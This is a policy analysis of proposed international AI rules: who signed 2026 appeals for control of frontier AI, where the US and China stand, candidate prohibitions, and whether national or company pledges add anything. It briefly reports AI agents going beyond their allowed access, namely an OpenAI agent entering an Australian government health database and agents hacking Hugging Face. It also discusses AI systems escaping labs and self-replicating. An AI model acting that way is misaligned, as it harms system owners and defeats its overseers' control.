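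News reports gave different totals for the signatories, mostly because they counted different things. The 22 names on the launch list represent 20 countries, because two are Finland's president and prime minister and one is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* also gave a total of 20 countries, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission a day after the launch. The launch list is a minimum, since the appeal stayed open for other leaders to endorse.

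Eight of the EU's 27 member states signed: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. Signatories outside the EU included Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the states that did not sign. Russia did not sign either.

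France's absence from the September appeal probably did not reflect opposition, because President Macron produced a similar text seven weeks later. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), issued on 9 November, cites the appeal among the efforts that prepared the way for it. Its supporters commit to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. France was the only country to sign it that had not already endorsed the September appeal. The other signatory countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway.

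Ten companies signed Macron's Paris Call, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but his government did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but did not agree on a level of risk at which they would have to stop. The French Center for AI Safety, one of the organisers of the 2025 red-lines campaign, complained that the text lacks teeth.

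### What Washington and Beijing have said

President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI, which he prefers to call superintelligence. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, repeated the rejection at the Security Council the next day. He supported international dialogue on new technologies but said it must not lead to global governance. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* also quotes him advising other governments to legislate for their own people, as the United States would for Americans.

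Kratsios had taken the same position in India seven months earlier, as Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* reported, so this is a settled policy. Its literal wording leaves some room for a floor, because a treaty that each party enforces through its own laws needs no global regulator, and Kratsios recommended national legislation. But this distinction would probably not persuade the administration. The treaty would need a technical body to keep its definitions current, and opponents could easily describe that body as the regulator they had warned about.

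China takes nearly the opposite view of process. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that states should form a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". In July, China had founded an intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. China, India and France also endorsed the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain declined, according to Tech Monitor. The declaration set out principles such as openness and inclusivity.

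China's support for a framework does not show that it would accept any particular ban. It has endorsed neither of this autumn's appeals, which both call for outside evaluation of models. A consensus-based framework would let China block whatever it disliked, as Russia and the United States could in Geneva. Still, a government that wants UN rules on AI is easier to bring into negotiations than one that opposes them.

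When Xi Jinping visited Washington on 24 September, the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline to warn each other of high-risk AI incidents, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). If an American company lost control of an agent that was attacking foreign networks, Washington could tell Beijing that this was an accident and not an act of war. That makes the hotline valuable, but it covers only what the governments do after something has gone wrong. Neither side agreed to prevent an incident or to prohibit the conduct that might cause one. They also planned a dialogue on AI for November, which commits them only to talk.

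China's account of the summit says that AI must always stay under human control, and both countries had already accepted human control for nuclear weapons. The September appeal, which China did not sign, uses almost the same words. A treaty could therefore open with this principle without offending anyone. But the principle would be nearly useless as a duty without a test for whether a developer has met it. A developer could claim to control an agent because an employee can switch it off, even if nobody is watching what the agent does.

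Trump explained after the summit why he had no interest in going further: "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot." A leader who reasons this way expects to gain by staying free while the other side is bound. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, argues that Beijing has its own reasons to wait. Chinese models are catching up and China is adding electricity capacity much faster than the United States, so a joint slowdown now would freeze an American lead that might otherwise shrink. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed it as fearmongering.

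These arguments concern limits on development and have much less force against a ban on uncontrolled self-replication. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Amodei himself suggested narrower agreements to the Security Council that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, together with ways to verify compliance. The Council has thus heard the idea of a short list, but it came from a company, and neither leading government has taken it up.

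### Two earlier texts

Even voluntary rules have been losing American support. In February 2026, a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, produced a non-binding declaration that affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged testing, training and clear chains of command. Only 35 of the more than 80 countries present endorsed it, and the United States and China were not among them. About 60 countries, including the United States, had backed a similar document in Seoul in 2024.

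Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which they want responsible limits but fear restraining themselves while their adversaries press on. That explanation fits a binding treaty better than principles that a government can ignore without legal consequences. Tension between the United States and its European allies may also have made some governments reluctant to sign anything. Whatever the reason, softening the text was not enough to persuade states to sign, which is evidence against the hope that nearly all states would accept a sufficiently modest floor.

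The Council of Europe's AI convention is formally binding but has not yet entered into force. The United States signed it under Biden but, given current US policy, is very unlikely to ratify it. China, India and Russia have not signed.

Article 16 is the closest the convention comes to a floor. It obliges each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that the party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The negotiators did not agree on which uses to prohibit, so a government could conduct the assessment properly, decide that no ban was necessary and still comply in full.

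That duty could still help the drafters of a later treaty. If parties published their assessments and many of them independently decided to ban the same use, drafters could base a common rule on that record of national practice. Suppose that fifteen governments banned AI systems that score citizens on their general behaviour. Drafters could compare the fifteen definitions and see which exceptions the police had demanded.

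### Positions on the main candidates

The table lists the main candidate prohibitions and what the largest players have said or done about each. "None known" means no known public position on an international ban.

| Candidate | United States | China | European Union | India | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving nuclear launch to AI | Agreed with China on human control in 2024 | Agreed with the US on human control in 2024 | No joint position known; France committed to human control in 2022 | None known | None known |
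| AI help with biological weapons | Bound by the 1972 weapons ban; none known on AI | Bound by the 1972 ban; none known on AI | All members bound by the 1972 ban; own law makes leading developers assess serious risks | Bound by the 1972 ban; none known on AI | Bound by the 1972 ban; none known on AI |
| Autonomous weapons | Opposes binding rules | Supports banning a very narrow class | Austria, Belgium and Ireland proposed binding talks | Voted against a UN resolution in 2023 and considers a treaty premature | Opposes binding rules |
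| Uncontrolled self-replication | None known | Says AI must stay under human control; none known on a ban | Commission president backs human control; none known on a ban | None known | None known |
| Mass surveillance or social scoring | None known | Backed UNESCO's non-binding text | Bans social scoring and some biometric identification at home | Backed UNESCO's non-binding text | Backed UNESCO's non-binding text |
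| Limits on training powerful models | Rejects them | Has not agreed to slow down | None known | None known | None known |

None of the five governments has said whether it would accept a prohibition on AI self-replication. Governments have had to take sides on autonomous weapons because they have argued about them for more than a decade. The five may have unstated objections to a ban on self-replication, but no minister would have to reverse a public refusal in order to sign.

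Nuclear launch is the only row in the table where both leading states have taken the same position on the conduct itself. The American commitment dates from the Biden administration, and a joint statement by two presidents is much easier to abandon than a treaty. All the governments in the table already accept the ban on biological weapons, but they would have to decide whether to extend it to AI developers.

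India has a large technology industry and nuclear weapons, and it did not endorse the September appeal at launch. Its vote against the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons shows that it will oppose most other governments when it thinks a rule threatens its security. Its position on most of the other candidate prohibitions is unknown. Russia's is too, but Russia, unlike India, has spent years obstructing the one set of negotiations in which prohibitions were seriously at stake.

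### A floor with or without the two leading states

Many people would conclude from this record that a floor without the United States and China would fail, because it would not reach the companies most likely to cause the harm. Australia's prime minister, for example, endorsed the September appeal and, two days later, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database. Australia can ban such conduct, investigate it and seek to punish the company, but it cannot inspect an American laboratory to make sure that the next agent stays inside its test environment.

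A treaty without the major powers may also lose the members it has. More than 160 states joined the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia, China and India never did. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania withdrew because they judged it too dangerous to stay bound while Russia was free to use mines. A government can sincerely want international limits and still abandon them when a dangerous neighbour has not joined. Finland's withdrawal took effect in January 2026, eight months before its president launched the appeal for control of frontier AI.

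Others think that willing states should agree on the floor first and let the leading powers join later. Campaigners argued this after the 2021 weapons talks failed, pointing to the same mine ban, which put pressure on governments that had stayed outside it. China's late accession to the Arms Trade Treaty gives this view some support. American policy can also change. The United States endorsed the Seoul document and signed the Council of Europe convention in 2024, then rejected global governance of AI under the next president. His successor will take office in January 2029, shortly after the new mandate on autonomous weapons expires. Even a sympathetic president would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and that requirement has kept the United States out of several treaties its diplomats helped to write.

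The willing states also have some influence over foreign companies in the meantime, because they can forbid anyone to supply a prohibited system on their territory, wherever its developer is based. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris text although their own government would not, which suggests that they care about their standing in these countries. A shared prohibition would be harder for a company to resist than twenty different national ones, and cheaper to obey.

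Which view is right depends largely on what the treaty prohibits. Members can do much on their own to restrict harmful products sold to their citizens, such as a chatbot that helps people make pathogens or a service for social scoring. Their rules would work less well against models that users can download from abroad, but would still remove the easiest way to get such products. Protection against a system that escapes from a laboratory and spreads across the world's computers depends on the country where the laboratory is. A treaty without the United States and China would do very little to reduce that danger, and limits on training would be similarly ineffective without them.

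A coalition that wants the two leading states to join later should draft the treaty with that in mind. It could invite both to the negotiations without giving either a veto, and put the prohibitions they are most likely to accept in self-contained articles. Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, has suggested exploring a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, which would suit this approach because China already wants the rules made at the UN. If a mainly European group drafted the prohibitions alone, China might promote a different list through the organisation it founded in July, and companies and smaller countries would then have to choose between the two lists.

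## What pledges would contain and whether they would add anything

Governments have been more enthusiastic about testing and incident reporting than about bans, so a treaty would probably collect pledges easily. The pledges are much less certain to change what anyone does. That depends on what governments promise and on what they and their companies would have done anyway.

### What a government could pledge

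Five subjects are obvious candidates for national schedules. Outsiders could count something under each, but the count would always leave out part of what matters.

| Pledge | What outsiders could count | What the count would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing before release | Share of large models that outside experts test | How thorough the tests are, and whether a bad result delays a release |
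| Incident reporting | Days allowed for a report, number of reports | Incidents that nobody notices or admits |
| Security of model weights | Whether developers have basic safeguards, such as limits on staff access | Whether those safeguards would stop a skilled thief |
| Safety research | Money spent each year | Whether the money is new, and what it buys |
| Help for poorer states | Money, computing time or training places | Whether the recipients can use them |

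Spending pledges are the easiest of these to count, but also the easiest to meet by relabeling existing spending. A ministry that already spends $100 million a year on computer science could call $30 million of it safety research and report an increase in safety spending without funding any new projects. Pledges of aid to poorer states have the same weakness if the money comes from an existing aid budget.

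A pledge based on the number of incident reports would be hard to judge. If Country A receives 10 reports one year and 40 the next, its AI systems may have become more dangerous, or its companies may have become more honest about reporting incidents. A reporting deadline makes a better pledge because a shorter deadline is clearly stricter. Secrecy complicates pledges to protect model weights, because a developer that publishes its defences in detail helps thieves.

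The share of large models tested is a convenient measure, but a government can raise it without any more testing. Suppose Country A's developers release 50 large models a year and outside experts test 20 of them, or 40%. If the government raises the size at which a model counts as large so that only 25 qualify, including the 20 already tested, the share doubles to 80%.

Some of these subjects could also go into the binding part of a treaty. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an Indian Express opinion article by a defence and technology adviser, proposes mandatory cross-border incident reporting and internationally agreed capability thresholds that trigger testing.

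### Measuring what a pledge adds

In symbols, the additionality of a pledge is:

*A* = *P* − max(*F*, *B*)

*P* is the pledge, *F* is the floor and *B* is the baseline. If the result is negative, *A* is zero. All figures have to use the same scale and refer to the same date.

Suppose a treaty has a same-scale floor, under which outside experts must test at least 30% of each party's large models before release. Without the treaty, outside experts would have tested 50% of Country A's large models before release. Country A pledges 60%.

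| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge compared with the floor | 60 − 30 | 30 points |
| What the pledge would add | 60 − max(30, 50) | 10 points |
| What it adds if Country A tests only 52% | 52 − max(30, 50) | 2 points |

Country A, which has 50 large models a year, promised five extra tests and delivered one. A reviewer who compared the result with the floor would praise the country for exceeding it by 22 percentage points, while one who compared it with the pledge would criticise a shortfall of 8. Neither would notice that the pledge had led to only one additional test.

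Most AI red lines set no minimum for testing, so the floor and the testing pledges cover separate subjects. *F* then drops out of the formula, leaving *A* = *P* − *B*, or zero if that is negative. The two can still overlap. The second draft of the self-replication ban, for instance, lists testing before release among the measures a state must take, so a pledge to test for self-replication would partly repeat the floor. For everything else, the result depends on the baseline, and any error in estimating the baseline carries over into *A*. Country A's pledge to test 60% of its models adds 20 points if it would otherwise have tested 40%, but nothing if it would have tested 60% anyway.

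### Why AI baselines are hard to fix

Once a treaty exists, nobody can observe the baseline, which is what would have happened without the treaty. Analysts have to estimate it from existing laws, company practice and announced plans, all of which can change within months in AI.

An analyst who estimated the American baseline in May 2026, for example, would have missed three developments later that year. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their release. On 29 September he and six companies signed an accord on safety controls, and on 4 October he announced a task force that would report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

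Company practice was changing at the same time. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) reported that OpenAI held back a planned model on 28 September because internal tests found that it did not meet safety standards. The company had good reason to be careful after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July. If American developers test more models in 2027, fear of another incident could explain the increase as easily as any pledge.

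Baselines can also fall, so a pledge to maintain current practice may be worth having. Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* describes how governments turned in 2025 from AI safety towards innovation, sovereignty and competition. Suppose Country A tests 50% of its models now but would test only 35% under its next government. A pledge of 50%, backed by a law that stays in force after the election, would add 15 percentage points even though the testing rate stayed the same.

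Negotiators could freeze the baseline, for example by counting only the laws and published company policies in force when talks began. Governments could not then manipulate it, but it would soon go out of date. If testing was going to rise from 50% to 65% over three years anyway, a frozen baseline would credit a pledge of 60% with a gain of ten percentage points, even though the country had promised less testing than it would have had without the treaty. A forecast would avoid this error, but a government that wrote its own would have a strong incentive to make it pessimistic.

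Better methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given level of ability, so a fixed definition of a "large model" covers a different group of systems each year. The same share measured in 2027 and in 2030 might correspond to quite different risks.

### National climate pledges and existing policies

The Paris Agreement provides the longest record of self-set national pledges. Each year the United Nations Environment Programme estimates how much the world will warm by 2100 under current policies, and how much it will warm if governments carry out their pledges in full. The Climate Action Tracker, a research project, makes a similar comparison.

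The 2025 figures below come from UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) and, for the Tracker, Common Dreams' *'Little to No Measurable Progress' on Climate* (2025). The 2026 figures come from Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) and Axadle's *Report warns world faces ‘irrecoverable overshoot’ on warming without rapid action*.

| Assessment | Current policies | Pledges met in full | Difference |
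|---|---|---|---|
| UNEP, 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C | 0.3–0.5°C |
| UNEP, 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C | 0.2°C |
| Climate Action Tracker, 2025 | 2.6°C | 2.6°C | None |
| Climate Action Tracker, 2026 | 2.7°C | 2.6°C | 0.1°C |

Eleven years after the Paris conference, national pledges for 2030 and 2035 would reduce projected warming by at most a fifth of a degree more than current policies. Long-term promises to reach net-zero emissions would lower UNEP's projection to about 2.1°C, but only if governments kept all of them for decades. The national pledges would cut global emissions by 5 to 8% between 2025 and 2030, while UNEP's most ambitious pathway requires a cut of 18%.

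The difference between current policies and pledges in UNEP's estimates shrank between 2025 and 2026. According to Mail & Guardian, this was mainly because UNEP removed the American pledge from its calculations after the United States left the Paris Agreement. A co-author of the UNEP report explained in NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) that upward revisions of past emissions also worsened the outlook. Climate comparisons shift for reasons unrelated to anyone's effort even though analysts have a common unit and long records, both of which AI analysts would lack.

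Data on individual countries show more clearly which pledges lack additionality. UNEP expects only six G20 members to meet their main 2030 targets under current policies: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Türkiye. A target that a country will meet without any new policy adds nothing to its existing policies. India's target limits emissions relative to the size of its economy, so India can meet it while its total emissions rise. Russia and Türkiye later filed new pledges that looked even weaker than their existing energy policies, according to The Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025). In the formula, *P* is then below *B*, and the additionality is zero.

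The United States, by contrast, pledged far more than its existing policies would achieve. Under President Biden, it promised to cut emissions by 61% from their 2005 level by 2035. It had cut them by 17% when the next administration abandoned the target. The 12% cut that He and colleagues expected if countries fully met their NDCs therefore relied partly on an American pledge that no longer exists.

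These comparisons probably understate the Paris Agreement's effect in one respect, because they use current policies as the baseline and governments may have adopted some of those policies to meet their pledges. If the world would be heading for 3.0°C of warming without the agreement, then the agreement has already prevented 0.2°C, and full delivery of the pledges would prevent another 0.2°C. Nobody knows how much warming there would be without the agreement, since cheaper solar panels and other causes also changed what governments and companies did.

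### The 2023 White House commitments

No government has yet filed an AI pledge under a treaty, so the best evidence on AI pledges comes from those made by companies. In 2023, the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on what the companies' systems could do.

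Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the companies had done by the end of 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the White House text, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own published documents contained enough evidence. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

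The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The averages also varied greatly between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 35% |
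| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The top result is misleading because many companies got full credit for marking content without making any audio or image models. The eight that did make them averaged 84%. The bottom result, for the security of model weights, is uncertain because the study's abstract gives 17% while its results give 23%. The difference exactly matches the score of one company, Palantir, which is listed in the text among those with no points but has full credit in the detailed scores. Security of model weights is the lowest-scoring of the eight commitments on either figure, although some companies may have had good security that they preferred not to describe.

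The 53% score estimates how much of each promise companies demonstrably kept, but not whether they would have done the same without promising. All 16 companies, for instance, published information on their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. A company that wants to sell a model has to tell customers what it can do. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that followed two months later, and the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the gap is due more to which companies signed early than to any effect of signing.

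The results on harder promises are more informative. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let its AI safety institute examine their models. They were also the only companies whose red-teaming covered every danger on the White House list, including models' ability to copy themselves. Both practices were burdensome and not every company adopted them, so they are more likely to have depended on some kind of pressure, but nobody has shown that the pressure came from the commitments.

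### The September 2026 accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement of 29 September 2026, repeats part of this experiment with fewer companies. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it with President Trump. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

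Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it gains access to other computer systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

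Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Its text leaves open whether governments will later turn the steps into law. The accord names no common auditor and sets no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so six companies could each hire a different auditor to check different things.

The accord originally contained no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed with the administration to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim to" have the board committees meet by the January date, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the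 auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. So by January outsiders may be able to count the companies that have an auditor, but they may not know what any auditor has found.

Companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised them before, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Wang and colleagues' scores support this. Five of the six signatories took part in the earlier commitments, and all five had published evidence of outside red-teaming by the end of 2024. The third layer may still add something, because an auditor who examines a company's controls does a different job from an expert who attacks its model. The second layer also resembles an earlier promise. In 2023 companies promised to empower their trust and safety teams, but of the five only Google earned the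 point for doing so. Repeating a promise that companies did not visibly keep could add more than repeating one they were already keeping, provided that they keep it this time.

The signatories also said they would adopt the controls even if these did not become mandatory, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. If they meant it, the accord has already raised the American baseline. A treaty schedule filed by the United States in 2027, promising that its leading developers would have external auditors, would then add almost nothing.

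### From companies to governments

Company promises are evidence of which wording produces results that outsiders can check. Wang and colleagues struggled to score some of the 2023 promises because the wording was so vague. "Protecting children", for instance, could mean filtering abusive images or supervising how children use a chatbot. Equally vague entries in a national schedule would be just as hard to score. The promises were also almost uniform across companies with very different businesses, so some firms promised to guard model weights they hardly produced. A treaty would have less of this problem because each government would write its own schedule.

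The low scores do not show that governments would keep as few of their promises. A company can change its own testing quickly, while a government must persuade, pay or compel a company to do so, and may have to pass a law first. But a law can cover firms that would never volunteer, and it can stay in force when a firm's management changes. An American testing law, for example, could cover Microsoft and Amazon, which the September accord did not.

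The high scores at the top do not carry over to national pledges either. The best performers in 2024 were large companies with safety staff, a reputation to protect and a government that might regulate them if they fell short. A government with few experts and no AI industry is in a different position. No one could threaten to regulate it, and its critics would be other governments and its own voters.

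Promises by the G7 governments offer a closer comparison. They made a record 70 technology commitments at their 2025 summit, about two-thirds of them on AI, according to Scott (2026), in *G7 France*. *G7 France* (2026), by the G7 Research Group, the academic network that scores these summits, puts average compliance with the digital commitments it has assessed at 74%, and at 83% for six commitments from 2025 as of that December. These percentages are less impressive than they look, because the group converts them from a scale of −1 to +1, so a country halfway between no compliance and full compliance receives 50%. A score of 74% is therefore only about halfway from that midpoint to full marks.

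High compliance may also reflect easy promises. In the same publication, *G7 France*, Dobson (2026) found that high scores on development came consistently from low-cost actions directly within leaders' control. If AI commitments follow the same pattern, G7 members will keep most of their promises to set up working groups and fewer of their promises that would inconvenience companies. This is the selection effect that Downs and colleagues described for treaties, and a pledge system is more exposed to it because each government sets its own pledges.

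### The case for pledges that add little at first

A pledge that adds nothing to existing policy can still be useful if it leads to further action later. Filing a schedule obliges a government to put its policy in writing, perhaps for the first time. Other governments can then compare it with their own, and campaigners, journalists and members of parliament can quote it when the government falls short. For example, Country B might pledge only that its banks and hospitals will keep reporting incidents once a year, as they already do. An opposition politician who learns that Country A requires reports within three days can then ask why Country B's hospitals need a year.

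There is decent evidence that pledges make it possible to compare what a party promises with what it does. UNEP could not have shown that Russia's and Türkiye's plans were weaker than their policies if the two countries had not filed plans. The AI company Anthropic publishes a page that matches each of its voluntary commitments to the steps it has taken. Wang and colleagues recommend the page as a model, although it does not prove that the steps are sufficient.

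The evidence that comparison changes behaviour is weaker. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kogen of an index that ranks technology and telecommunications companies on their respect for users' rights. Kogen drew on internal documents and interviews, including with representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil-society groups, and concluded that the index gave social movements clear and newsworthy information they could use. This finding supports the idea that domestic groups will cite scores, but it does not measure how much companies changed as a result, and people who use an index may overrate its influence.

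Bill Hare, head of the research institute Climate Analytics, says the Paris Agreement "helped steer countries' policies and public expectations", as quoted in e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. Before the agreement, scientists warned of up to 5°C of warming, compared with about 2.8°C under current policies. But 5°C was the top of the range, so this comparison overstates the improvement. Solar capacity has also grown seven times faster than UNEP's 2015 report projected. UNEP's 2026 assessment drew on more than 220 policy evaluations, in which carbon taxes and emissions trading reduced emissions by 5 to 13%. This is good evidence that climate policies work, but it is much harder to establish whether pledges brought those policies about.

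Governments have also been slow to strengthen weak pledges, although the Paris Agreement expects each one to go further than the last. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP*, only 64 parties had submitted or announced new NDCs by the September 2025 deadline, and only 13 countries, with less than 1% of global emissions, had updated their 2030 targets. A year later, Mexico was the only G20 country whose latest plan had strengthened its 2030 target. Exposing weak pledges evidently is not enough to embarrass most governments into doing more.

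Voluntary rules on state behaviour in cyberspace are a slightly more favourable precedent. A UN expert group agreed on 11 such norms in 2015, including that states should not attack critical infrastructure, and two successor groups reaffirmed them in 2021. The Indian Express article argues that the norms built habits of consultation and a common language even without enforcement. It offers no evidence that states attacked one another less, and it warns that with AI there may not be a decade for such habits to form.

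The main objection to starting with weak pledges is that they may take too long to improve. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, notes that governments needed 21 years of climate conferences to reach the Paris Agreement, and urges them to begin serious talks on binding AI agreements without waiting for scientific consensus. If national schedules ran for three years and improved only in the second round, developers would have released several generations of models before then. Weak pledges are easier to defend when binding prohibitions already cover the worst dangers, particularly if the parties can later turn widely shared pledges into binding rules.

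Pledges could also do harm if people mistook them for progress. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action while a company changes nothing. One simple safeguard is to print the baseline next to the pledge. In its entry on testing, Country A would state that outside experts now test 50% of its large models, that it expects this share to reach 55% in three years under existing policy, and that it promises 60%. The government might understate the 55% forecast, but the forecast would be public, so the country's own companies and researchers could contradict it.

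## How a mandatory minimum and voluntary effort affect each other

Printing the baseline next to a pledge shows whether a government plans to do more than it would have done anyway, but not whether the treaty's binding floor changed that plan. A floor might encourage governments to do more voluntarily, discourage them, or make no difference. The option to make pledges could also affect the floor, by letting negotiators settle for fewer binding rules.

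Four effects are plausible. To compare them, suppose again that without a treaty, outside experts would test 50% of Country A's large models, and that negotiators are considering a floor of 30% for every party.

| Effect | How it would work | Testing in Country A |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | The government decides that 30% is enough | Falls from 50% towards 30% |
| Replacement | The government keeps its total the same, but 30 of the 50 points are now compulsory | Stays at 50% |
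| Reassurance | Rivals must now test too, so the government risks less by testing more | Rises above 50% |
| Escape route | Reluctant governments offer to pledge testing instead, and negotiators drop the floor | Stays at 50% unless its own pledge changes it |

A country that would otherwise test only 10% of its models has to test 30%, as long as negotiators keep the floor. A floor can therefore raise the total amount of testing worldwide even if some ambitious governments respond by doing less. If countries can escape the floor, that gain is lost, because nothing then requires those testing the least to do more.

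### When a minimum becomes a ceiling

Villalobos and Maas warn that some governments may treat a convention's minimum duties as the most they should do, or meet only those duties and delay more urgent action. They cite research that holds the 1992 climate convention's lack of concrete obligations partly responsible for slow emission cuts. That example suggests that a vague minimum can fail to prompt governments to act, but it doesn't show that a minimum held back governments that would have done more.

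By contrast, the wetlands convention requires each party to list only one site, but parties have listed an average of about 13. Treaty drafters can also make clear that a duty is only a starting point. Villalobos and Maas mention the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, under which measures to reduce demand "may include" higher taxes and governments are free to add others.

The ceiling effect could come from resentment. People who would have made a generous effort may make a smaller one once somebody imposes a minimum on them, which Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld (2006) called the "hidden costs of control". *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) reports that in later experiments a compulsory minimum reduced the contributions of otherwise cooperative people in specific circumstances, but other experiments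 found little or no reduction. Resentment should also be weaker under a treaty, because governments negotiate the minimum themselves and can refuse it.

A political version of the effect seems more likely. When charities receive government grants, they often cut back their own fund-raising, which reduces private gifts. Campaigners who win an AI treaty might likewise move on to another cause. A minister facing demands for a stricter testing law could reply that the country already meets its international duties.

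### Replacement and reassurance in the laboratory

Most economic research on whether compulsory effort replaces voluntary effort is about charitable giving. In the simplest model, donors care only about how much money they keep and how much the charity receives in total. If the government taxes each donor $10 and gives the money to the charity, each donor can keep both amounts the same by cutting her own gift by $10. Compulsory giving then replaces voluntary giving dollar for dollar, which economists call complete crowding out.

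*An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (Andreoni, 1993) tested this prediction on 108 economics students, who played in groups of three with seven tokens each per round. Everyone earned more when the group contributed more, but each player earned the most by leaving most of the contributing to the others. Purely self-interested players would each contribute three tokens and earn 61 cents. If all three contributed six tokens, each would earn $1.09, but a player who then dropped to zero would earn $2.10.

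In the main comparison, 36 students could contribute any number of tokens, while another 36 had to contribute at least two. Both groups played 20 rounds and changed partners every four rounds. Self-interested players had no reason to change their total contribution, because the compulsory amount was below three tokens.

| | No minimum | Two tokens compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 2.78 | 3.35 |
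| Voluntary part | 2.78 | 1.35 |
| Average in the last round with the same partners | 2.63 | 2.95 |
| Choices of four tokens or more | 25.6% | 38.9% |

The rule required each player to contribute two tokens, but the average contribution rose by only 0.57. The other 1.43 tokens replaced what players would have contributed voluntarily, so crowding out was 71.5%. Crowding out reached 84% in the last round of each set of four, when cooperating could no longer influence the same partners. Two further groups of 18 students faced the same minimum but saw the choices presented differently, and they contributed 3.35 and 3.50 tokens on average, so the layout of the payoff table probably didn't cause the result.

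The distribution of choices also suggests that the minimum reassured some players. If the rule had only lifted players from zero or one token to two, the average contribution would have risen by about 0.25. The rest of the increase, about 0.32, came from players who contributed more than they had to. Andreoni suggests that generous people hold back when they fear that others will take advantage of them, and that a compulsory minimum limits how far others can do so. Without a minimum, a player who contributed five tokens would earn only 10 cents if her partners gave nothing. With the minimum, she would earn at least 35 cents. This explanation fits the results, but they do not prove it, because Andreoni did not measure the players' motives.

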